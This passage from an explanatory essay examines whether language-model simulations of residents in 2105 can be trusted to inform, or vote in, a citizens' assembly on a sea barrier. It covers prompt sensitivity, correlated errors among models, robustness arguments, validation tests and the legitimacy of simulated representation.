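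In a second study, Cummins re-examined a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to fill in answers to an American election survey. They had measured how strongly each pair of answers, such as ideology and vote, went together, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and real patterns. Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 respondents and 66 set-ups, of which 53 produced enough usable answers to analyse. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across those 53, so two researchers using the same people and questions could have reported a clear success and a failure.

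No set-up was best at everything. The one that scored 0.84 did worse than most in the first study, and newer models had no consistent advantage. Cummins also chose a set-up using half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. In the first study, the chosen set-up missed the correlation by only 0.003 in the first half but by 0.38 in the second. In the second study, which had a larger sample, the chosen set-up did nearly as well in the second half (0.80) as in the first (0.88).

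The assembly has no second half of the data on which to test its choice of set-up. An organiser who wanted the barrier could try a dozen sensible prompts and present the most favourable result, and nobody could show that the other eleven were better. Cummins recommends publishing the results of every plausible set-up together. If support for the barrier ranged from 35% to 80%, delegates would at least see how much the result depended on the organisers' choices.

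Changing the model may affect simulated opinions more than any other change. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations of a social network while varying seven features, including its size, structure and the presence of a biased news source. The model had the largest influence on how opinions moved, although it explained only about 9% of the variation in how far the group moved towards consensus. They had no human opinions for comparison, so their results cannot show which model was most realistic.

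### Models that are wrong together

Agreement between models from different companies therefore seems to be stronger evidence than agreement between rewordings of a prompt, but how strong it is depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced agreement rates of 13% and 33%.

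Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes, which suggests that common origins contribute. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. An assembly that chose the best available models from several companies might therefore get less variety than it expected.

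#### The effective number of models

The discount for correlated survey questions applies to panels of models too. Suppose that *n* models make errors with the same variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent models would have a variance of *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

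*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For ten models with *r* = 0.2, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6. Doubling the panel to twenty raises it only to about 4.2, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1 / *r*, which is 5.

Several groups have measured *r* for model judges, which are language models that grade or label text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two responses to a prompt was better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked judges whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data.

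| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five openly available models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but together they gave little more evidence than one independent judge. In Kohli's main test, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. By the same calculation, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across Kohli's three datasets, so people judging the same sentences made more varied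 mistakes than the models did.

It is less clear whether a new model adds more than a new prompt. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one dataset but not on their main one.

The effective number can also hide a cluster of judges that fail together, because it is based on an average over all pairs. Hossain and colleagues changed some of the reference answers so that a group of judges with a similar bias would be wrong together. The majority's verdicts became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

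#### What diversity buys

Choosing models from different families sounds like an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on "false agreement", in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the rate of false agreement is

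*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the probability that both accept the same false claim is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts this false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving *r* at 0.36 cuts it to 4.2%, so making the models more accurate can reduce false agreement much more than making them more diverse.

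Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. False agreement was about as common between models from different families as between models from the same family. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

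A more diverse panel can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three leading models from different companies.

### From right answers to preferences

Most of these tasks have an answer key, but nobody has one for the residents of 2105, so nobody can calculate *r* for the question about the barrier. Applying these figures to simulated preferences means extrapolating from one kind of task to another.

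The closest evidence comes from a task on which people disagree. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how closely the combined answers of 32 models matched the spread of labels that many people had given to the same sentences. On three datasets, the panel matched the spread only about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would have. Adding more models of the same kind without limit would have raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The results show that models can share errors even on questions where the target is a spread of human answers. The figures do not carry over directly to an opinion poll, because the models were not playing personas and the questions concerned the meaning of sentences.

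Models can also share errors about values. All four models that Daryani and colleagues tested understated steady changes in countries' values, so an average of the four would have understated them too.

At least three common causes could produce such agreement. One is overlapping training data, since developers use much the same websites, books and news. Another is similar fine-tuning, in which developers further train models to give answers that living people or other models rate highly, though how much this contributes is less certain. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models in one such way, the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, but the training was brief and the result depended on which models they included.

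The cause of agreement that matters most for the assembly is a shared bias towards present values. Five models trained on today's text could all attribute today's opinions about taxes, property and risk to the residents of 2105, adding only a few references to higher sea levels.

### Why instability tells us more than stability

If one model returns 64% for the barrier and another returns 35%, at least one of them is wrong by 14.5 points or more, whatever the survey of 2105 finds. Two models that agree on 64% could both be right, or both be wrong by 40 points.

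Gorbett and colleagues make the same point with contradictions. They paired each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. If two models both accept both claims, they share a mistake that anyone can detect without an answer key. On three datasets, 8 to 37% of what the models jointly accepted was false, but this check alone could certify a rate of only 2 to 11%. In the other shared mistakes, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no one can identify these mistakes from the answers alone, because the answers would be the same if the other claim were true.

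The organisers could use the contradiction check now by asking each simulated resident whether the city should have built the barrier instead of moving uphill and, in a separate run, whether it should have moved uphill instead of building the barrier. A resident who says yes to both has not expressed a usable preference.

However, a faithful forecast of a survey should contain some instability, because real people sometimes agree with whatever a pollster suggests and do not always repeat their own answers. A simulation can also be too stable. Cummins describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which small rewordings changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgements, but the models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. The organisers should therefore also put the reworded questions to living residents, and count instability against the simulation where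 it exceeds the residents'.

The less likely models are to agree on a false prediction, the more their agreement should raise confidence in it. Suppose the organisers initially think that a majority of residents in 2105 is as likely to favour the barrier as to oppose it. Five models then all predict a majority in favour. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five make this prediction is about 33% (0.8⁵) if it is true and about 0.03% (0.2⁵) if it is false. Their agreement is therefore about a thousand times more likely if the prediction is true, and the organisers can be 99.9% confident in it.

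Now suppose that all five models tend to project today's opinion, which favours the barrier. The probability that all five predict a majority in favour might be 90% if there will be such a majority and 70% if there won't. The same unanimous result should raise the organisers' confidence in that majority only from 50% to 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)).

### Independent lies

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that if several models simplify the same problem differently and still give a similar result, that result does not depend on the details of any one of them. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the philosophical debate that followed about what such agreement proves. The philosopher William Wimsatt added that the methods must be at least partly independent, and warned of "illusory robustness"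 when researchers assume independence on weak evidence. A panel of language models trained on much the same text runs that risk.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more basic objection in 1993. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they called the practice a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Comparing models with one another adds no observation of the world. Bycroft's *Going Outside the Model* (2010) reports that they also thought the idea of robustness lacked a proper definition.

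Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of segregation in which people move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Suppose every version of the model gives the same result, however far its simulated people can see. We can apply that result to real cities only if one of the versions describes real people correctly. Likewise, if the organisers knew that at least one model on their panel was right about 2105, unanimous agreement would settle the matter. They do not know this, and they cannot infer it from the agreement.

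Weisberg defended the practice by adding a step. As Houkes and colleagues describe it, once models agree, researchers should identify the features that the models share and that produce the common result. The organisers could do something similar with their prompts. If support stays near 64% when they change the persona's age, job and income, but falls to 45% when they leave out the projected flood deaths, the result depends heavily on that projection, which living experts can examine.

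In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker considered arguments that agreement among climate models makes a prediction likely to be true, should greatly increase scientists' confidence in it, or makes their evidence for it more secure. She found that none of these arguments justified any of the three conclusions for the models of the time. The case for relying on agreement is even weaker for language models, which lack the physical laws built into climate models.

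In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier attributes the problem to the hypotheses rather than the models, arguing that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only between hypotheses that exclude each other. If models agree that most residents will favour the barrier, that can count against the hypothesis that most will oppose it. But agreement that residents will favour it out of fear of floods would not count against the hypothesis that they will favour it out of pride in the city, because both could be true. Even when the hypotheses exclude each other, the models would need some chance of making different errors for their agreement to be reliable evidence.

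### Variations that would make agreement count

Houkes and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's settings, changing its central assumptions, and changing the whole modelling method. Changing the method has the best claim to independence but is the hardest to carry out. For simulated preferences, the smallest change is a new temperature or wording. Training on different text is a larger change because it affects what the model could have learned about people. The largest would be to forecast without a language model, as with the Swedish group's method based on moral arguments. If that method and a language model both predicted growing support for moving uphill, they would be less likely to share a mistake than two chatbots would, though the Swedish method still relies on living people to rate the arguments.

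Models trained mainly on different languages would also help. A model trained mostly on Japanese or Arabic writing would have learned from a different record of how people think about family, property and the state. Translating the prompt for the same model is a much weaker test, because the model still draws on what it learned in other languages. Even separately trained models would have some of the same translated books, international news and climate reports in their training data, so the organisers should expect partial independence at best.

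Comparing models trained on text from different periods is the most direct way to address the pull towards present values. Time-bounded models cannot have absorbed the opinions of the 2020s if their training text contains nothing written after the cutoff. The organisers could describe the barrier, its costs and the rising sea to models whose text ends in 1913, 1930 and 1946, and compare their answers with those of a present-day model. If all four favoured the barrier, present values alone would be unlikely to explain the agreement. But the older text is mostly published books and newspapers, so the agreement might come from the views of people who got into print.

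Researchers could also measure how independent the models are by giving a panel many backtest questions and calculating how strongly the models' errors correlate. Ten models would count as about 5.3 independent ones if the correlation *r* were 0.1, but only 1.2 if it were 0.8. The test would require models without leakage, because models trained on the survey results would make too few real prediction errors to compare. The estimate would apply to 2105 only if the models' errors about future people were as strongly correlated as their errors about past ones.

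Disagreement in such a test would also be useful. Houkes and colleagues observe that failure to reproduce a result with another method can reveal an unnoticed assumption. If answers from models trained on recent English text favoured the barrier, while answers from those trained on older or foreign text favoured moving uphill, the organisers could compare the reasons given. They might find that the first set of answers was based on the assumption that a family keeps a private house for generations, and the second on the assumption that people move. The assembly could then debate which of these the residents of 2105 are more likely to believe.

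## What evidence would justify which uses

Delegates who use simulated answers only to find assumptions worth debating can tolerate many errors that would matter if the same answers counted as votes. Trust in a simulation therefore has to be justified for each use, by good evidence that the simulation avoids the errors that matter for that use, given how much harm they would do and whether anyone could notice them in time.

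A Baltimore study shows that a simulation can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated respondents could help survey designers choose among draft questions. They gave GPT-4.1 the demographic details of each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, along with that person's answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions planned for 2026. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the new wave began, and 1,161 residents then took the survey.

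The simulation put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71. It was better at predicting which questions would divide residents of Baltimore City from those of Baltimore County (0.88). But on 20 of the 22 questions, the spread of simulated answers differed clearly from the real one. For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of the real ones. A survey designer with room for only ten questions could use the ranking, but a transport planner who relied on the 85% figure would be badly misled.

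Psychology researchers have begun to match evidence to use in a similar way. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) does not call for evidence about how a model arrives at its answers if the model is only a research tool, such as a text classifier. It recommends such evidence for models that simulate people and requires it for models meant to explain human thinking.

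A simple calculation shows why the required confidence varies. Suppose that relying on a good simulation brings a benefit *B*, relying on a bad one does harm *C*, and the probability that the simulation is good enough is *p*. Relying on it pays off on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a good list of neglected concerns does four times as much good as a bad list does harm by wasting time, the assembly needs a confidence of only 0.2 that the list is good to justify using it. If a wrong vote does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assembly needs a confidence of 0.9 that the vote is right.

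### How much a passed test should change

Suppose the organisers think there is a 20% chance that a simulator is trustworthy for their purpose. "Trustworthy" might mean that its forecasts miss by less than ten points on most questions. They have a test that a trustworthy simulator passes 90% of the time. The less often untrustworthy simulators pass, the more a pass should raise the organisers' confidence.

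If 200 of 1,000 such simulators are trustworthy, about 180 of those will pass. If 60% of the 800 untrustworthy ones also pass, that adds 480, so only 180 of the 660 that pass, or 27%, are trustworthy. If 20% of the untrustworthy ones pass, that adds 160, so 180 of the 340 that pass, or 53%, are trustworthy.

| How often untrustworthy simulators pass | Confidence after a pass | After two independent passes | After a failure |
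|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Passing the easiest of these tests should barely raise the organisers' confidence in the simulator, but failing it should make them nearly give up on it. Passing a second test helps as much as the table suggests only if the two tests could mislead independently of each other. Two backtests on the same decades of American opinion would not meet that condition.

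The organisers can deliberately enter bad simulators to estimate how often such simulators pass. They could enter a rule that always returns today's opinion, a rule that always predicts a liberal shift, and a model with scrambled personas. Bafna and colleagues tested two similar entries, statistical baselines built only from the 2025 answers, which had rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.19 on the average answers. Their study treated a correlation of 0.31 as too low to count as a success, so both baselines would have failed the test that the model passed. Real untrustworthy simulators may be harder to catch than deliberately bad ones, so this estimate is probably too low.

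The starting probability, which nobody can look up, also matters a great deal. A sceptic who started at 0.02 would reach only 0.08 after a simulator passed the test that 20% of bad simulators pass. One good result is therefore unlikely to end the disagreement between sceptics and enthusiasts.

### Prompting a discussion

When a persona is used only to start a discussion, a poor one wastes a few minutes, and participants can tell if its questions lead nowhere. The organisers need evidence that it improves discussion more than something simpler would, not that it resembles anyone who will live in 2105. They could randomly give some groups the persona and others a printed card that reads "What would someone born in 2070 ask?", then have people who do not know which groups had the persona rate the discussions.

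Some researchers think simulations for policy should go no further than this kind of use. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, points to older computer models of society, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which showed that neighbourhoods could become sharply divided even if residents had only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. People learned from the model by changing its rules and seeing when segregation appeared, not by using it to predict what would happen in a particular city. With a language model, users tend to ask a question and judge the answer as a prediction. Chen argues that greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because policy questions often have no answer that anyone could know in advance. Users should instead judge the simulation by whether it raises considerations they had missed and whether changing the conditions changes the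 results.

This is a persuasive argument for an assembly to use personas to compare scenarios. Delegates could vary the sea level, upkeep costs and migration, and see which changes the personas' answers most, instead of asking what residents of 2105 want. Hullman and colleagues also consider uncorrected simulations useful for many exploratory tasks, but want statistical calibration when researchers are trying to confirm a result.

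Chen acknowledges that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight. Delegates may remember that the nurse born in 2070 wanted the barrier and forget that she was only there to start a discussion. Luo and colleagues, in their paper on preconditions for policy simulations, warn that even a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record and later decisions cite it. The organisers could reduce this risk by recording the questions the personas raised and leaving out any percentages.

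### Listing concerns that the assembly may have missed

A list of concerns may include false leads, which waste time but which delegates and experts can usually recognise. It may also omit something important, which is harder to notice, especially if people stop looking because the list is long and fluent.

Setälä distinguishes misrepresenting future generations' interests from neglecting them altogether. A list of concerns can reduce neglect even if the simulation misrepresents how many people will hold each one. If one persona asks who will repair the pumps during a war, the assembly can consider the question without knowing whether 2% or 60% of future residents will worry about it.

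*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that a simulation still needs scrutiny when researchers call it exploratory. The simulation's findings should hold when the prompt is reworded and should lead to claims that researchers can test without the model. The second requirement suits the assembly well. If personas often resent upkeep costs more than construction costs, researchers can ask people in towns with old sea barriers whether they feel the same. The first requirement seems too strict for a list of concerns, since a question that appears under only one of ten wordings may still be a good one. It is more appropriate if the organisers claim that a concern is common.

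Evidence about omissions could come from old projects. Suppose residents of a town with a forty-year-old barrier have raised 40 distinct complaints about it, 15 of which the original planners had foreseen. Researchers give the plans to a model that has no information about what happened next, and it lists 18 of the 40, including nine that the planners missed. Similar results across a dozen projects would be enough to justify this use, provided delegates did not have to read through hundreds of false leads. The assembly should still write its own list before reading the model's, so that the model adds to people's thinking rather than replacing it.

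### Forecasting opinion with error bars

A forecast that 64% of residents will support the barrier, give or take 15 points, may influence how much a city spends and where it builds. If the forecast is badly wrong, the city may leave later residents with a structure they resent paying for. Nobody at the assembly can notice the error, so the evidence for trusting the forecast has to come from the accuracy of earlier forecasts by the same method.

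*Backtesting with LLMs*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, explains why such a record might earn trust. Nobody backtests human traders, because they cannot forget what happened and say what they would have done in 2016. Investors judge them by their results instead. Language models cannot forget either, so it is reasonable to judge them the same way. This does not require understanding how a model works, just as investors need not understand how a successful trader thinks. People who trust human experts because of their records need a good reason to treat a model differently.

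A forecasting record supports only forecasts of the same kind and time horizon. FutureSearch reports that a paper portfolio based on its forecasts returned 26.6% between August 2025 and May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the S&P 500 index of American shares. Those forecasts concern company revenues, margins and payouts five or more years ahead, so nine months of share prices are weak evidence of whether they are right.

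#### What a strong test would look like

The best feasible evidence would come from prospective tests, and Bafna and colleagues show that these are practical. They fixed the model, prompt, predictions and pass marks in advance and reported failures as well as successes. The simulation did not reliably rank the questions by how much people's answers varied or by how conservatives and liberals differed.

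Their test provides little evidence about whether the model can predict changes in opinion, though. On 44 questions that the survey asked in both years, the order of the average answers was almost identical (rank correlation 0.98), so there was little change to predict. The test also relied on far more personal information than anyone has about people born in 2070. The simulated respondents were also too well informed. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but the real figure was 56%. A simulation of a city in 2105 might likewise greatly overstate how many residents have firm opinions about the sea barrier.

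A harder test would predict the views of today's children and score the predictions when they are old enough for adult surveys. Researchers could publish forecasts now for people who will be 18 to 25 in several later years:

| Survey year | Age of these respondents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 13 to 20 |
| 2036 | 8 to 15 |
| 2046 | 5 or younger, and some not yet born |
| 2056 | none yet born |

Each survey would test the forecasts over a longer period and on a group about which the model had less information. If the forecasts for 2031 were no better than assuming that young adults will answer as young adults do now, there would be little reason to rely on those for 2056. If the forecasts were clearly better than that assumption in 2031, 2036 and 2046, a city could begin to use forecasts over similar periods, but it would still have no evidence about forecasts 80 years ahead.

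Researchers would need to keep a frozen copy of the model as well as its predictions, because companies update and withdraw their models. Otherwise nobody could later check how the predictions depended on the prompt or ask the same model a new question. But by 2046 a frozen model will be 20 years old, and the city will want to use a newer one that has no such record. Researchers can partly solve this by repeating the procedure with each new generation of models. If ten successive models all predict preferences well five years ahead, the record supports the procedure and not only one old model.

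People who do not know how opinion has been moving should choose the questions. They could draw them at random from a survey's archive, or use questions that survey staff wrote for other purposes, as in Baltimore. Nine of the 22 Baltimore questions were completely new, three had appeared with different answer scales, and ten had appeared in 2024 but not in 2025. Without those ten, the correlation for average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80, so the model was not just reproducing old results. A test for today's children should also include questions written by teenagers, who may care about things older researchers would not think to ask about.

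Researchers should also say beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose they publish 80% intervals for 50 questions. If the intervals are well calibrated and the errors are independent, about 40 results should fall inside them, and the chance of 33 or fewer is about 1.4%. The researchers could commit to calling 33 or fewer a failure. But opinions on different questions move together, so the true chance that well-calibrated intervals fail is higher, and the researchers should repeat the test in several countries. They also need a rule about width, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the result but is useless.

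Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. For example, a city that has already promised its voters a barrier should not choose the questions, the baseline or the pass mark.

A series of such tests would be sufficient evidence for forecasts ten years ahead if the model clearly beat the simple baselines and its intervals contained about the stated share of results. No city can have this evidence for forecasts of 2105 before it decides on the barrier. But the barrier is meant to last 150 years, and later assemblies will decide whether to raise, repair or abandon it. Predictions published now could help those assemblies, although they can't be tested in time for the first decision.

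### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

One way to get some evidence about a forecast before the outcome is known is to check whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the sea will rise by more than 80 centimetres by 2105, and an 80% chance that most residents will favour the barrier if it does. The chance that both happen must be 40% (0.5 × 0.8). If the model gives 55% when asked about both together, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

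*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how serious a contradiction between forecasts is by how much money a bettor could make from it. If a forecaster gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

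Researchers applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters based on eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolved within months. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The check on conditional probabilities, as in the sea level example, correlated most strongly with accuracy (0.69 to 0.92). The simplest check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. On one set of questions, forecasters who did better on it were slightly less accurate.

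Part of the link between consistency and accuracy probably exists because better models are better at both, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance would pass several of the checks without knowing anything. Consistency checks are therefore useful for rejecting a forecast, but passing them is weaker evidence of accuracy once developers train models to pass. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the link holds over several years.

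The other method, reciprocal scoring, is designed for questions that nobody can resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, and paying each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

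Karger and colleagues first tried this on questions whose answers could later be checked, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), and the third could win one regardless of what they forecast. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. On a measure that also covered the forecasters' uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

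In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 was far below the count of almost 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 for 2021, although the count was already close to 317,000 by the end of September. These totals show that two careful teams can agree and make the same large mistake, though they do not show that the ranking of the policies was wrong.

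The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is imprecise but centred on the truth. Forecasters' information about opinion in 2105 may all be biased towards present opinion. Reciprocal scoring would then reward forecasters for sharing that bias and penalise anyone who correctly foresaw a reversal that the other team would miss. There is also no panel with a proven 80-year record for them to match. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions but allow that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

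Reciprocal scoring can still make people think harder about an unanswerable question and reveal how far informed people disagree. It works less well with language models, because two copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly without any information about 2105.

### Casting a vote or a veto

Suppose the city reserves 20 of the assembly's 100 seats for simulated residents of 2105. The model's 64% support for the barrier gives 13 votes in favour and seven against. If the 80 living members split 52 to 28 for the barrier, it wins however the simulated members vote. If they split 41 to 39, the simulated votes bring the total to 54 to 46 in favour. But if real support in 2105 were 41%, an accurate simulation would have cast eight votes for the barrier and 12 against, and the barrier would have lost by 49 to 51. The simulation's error would then have determined the decision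 on a project lasting 150 years, and nobody could have detected the error at the time.

The best argument for giving a simulation a vote depends on its accuracy. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good digital representative by its effect on the group's decision. The representative need not use the same words as the person it stands for, as long as the decision turns out as good for everyone as it would have if that person had taken part. On this view, a perfect simulation of the residents of 2105 would give them the same influence they would have had by taking part. Leaving their seats empty is not neutral, because it gives them no influence.

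Many people would deny that accurately predicting someone's preferences gives anyone the right to vote on their behalf. If a polling company could predict your vote with 99% accuracy, it would still have no right to fill in your ballot. You can choose a representative, complain about what they do and replace them. Future people can do none of this, so making a simulation of them more accurate would improve its forecasts without giving it more authority to decide for them.

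Living citizens could vote to give simulated residents some seats. The authority would then come from the citizens, who could take it back, and evidence of accuracy would only be a reason for them to grant it. A defender could object that the polling example is unfair because you can vote for yourself and future people cannot, and that parents and legal guardians decide for small children who never chose them. But a guardian's authority comes from the law, not from being good at predicting what the child will want. Courts can also remove a bad guardian, and children grow up and can object.

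*Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), an overview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, agrees that the traditional idea of representation, with its authorisation and accountability, does not fit future generations. It considers the problem solvable because political theorists have described other kinds of representation. But it notes that each generation will probably have its own priorities. Residents of 2105 might want lower upkeep costs, while those of 2150 might wish their predecessors had spent more, so a single block of votes for "the future" would have to favour one over the other.

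In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Hyams (2022) proposes that future generations should be represented by people they could reasonably be expected to accept. This favours people whom climate change already affects directly, since their experience is closer to that of later generations. Accuracy would matter under this standard, because future people would presumably reject a proxy that got their views wrong. But the organisers could not establish acceptance by asking the simulated residents, since a model that is wrong about what residents want may also be wrong about whether they would accept it.

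On the *Habermolt* platform, where AI delegates represent living people, only eight of the 91 users with delegates had ever revised a delegate's opinion, although they could at any time. The delegates' opinions also resembled one another more when the delegates wrote them without first interviewing the user about the topic. Designers therefore cannot treat a user's silence as approval. Still, unlike a person born in 2070, a living user who discovers a mistake can correct it before the next decision.

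Ghenis, who forecasts American values to 2100, takes a position between these views. He argues that forecasts should inform democratic choices but not replace them, because predicting that people will come to value something does not show that we should act on it now. Ghenis would let the public help decide which future scenarios the forecasts assume, and would prohibit using a forecast without a democratic mandate to override what living people explicitly want.

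That exception allows the citizens to grant simulated residents a vote. To do so responsibly, they would need evidence that the simulation is accurate over the relevant time span, and a procedure for living people to review the simulation and end its mandate. Such evidence will not exist for many decades, and even then it would not be enough where the decision itself shapes what people later want.

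A veto needs at least as much evidence as a vote, because it can defeat a large majority. Blocking the barrier might leave the residents of 2105 without protection from the sea, so a veto isn't necessarily the cautious choice. A power to delay would be easier to justify. If the simulated residents could only require the assembly to wait three months and vote again, a mistake would usually delay the decision by three months, and living members could overrule it. This power would need about as much evidence as using the simulation to list missed concerns.
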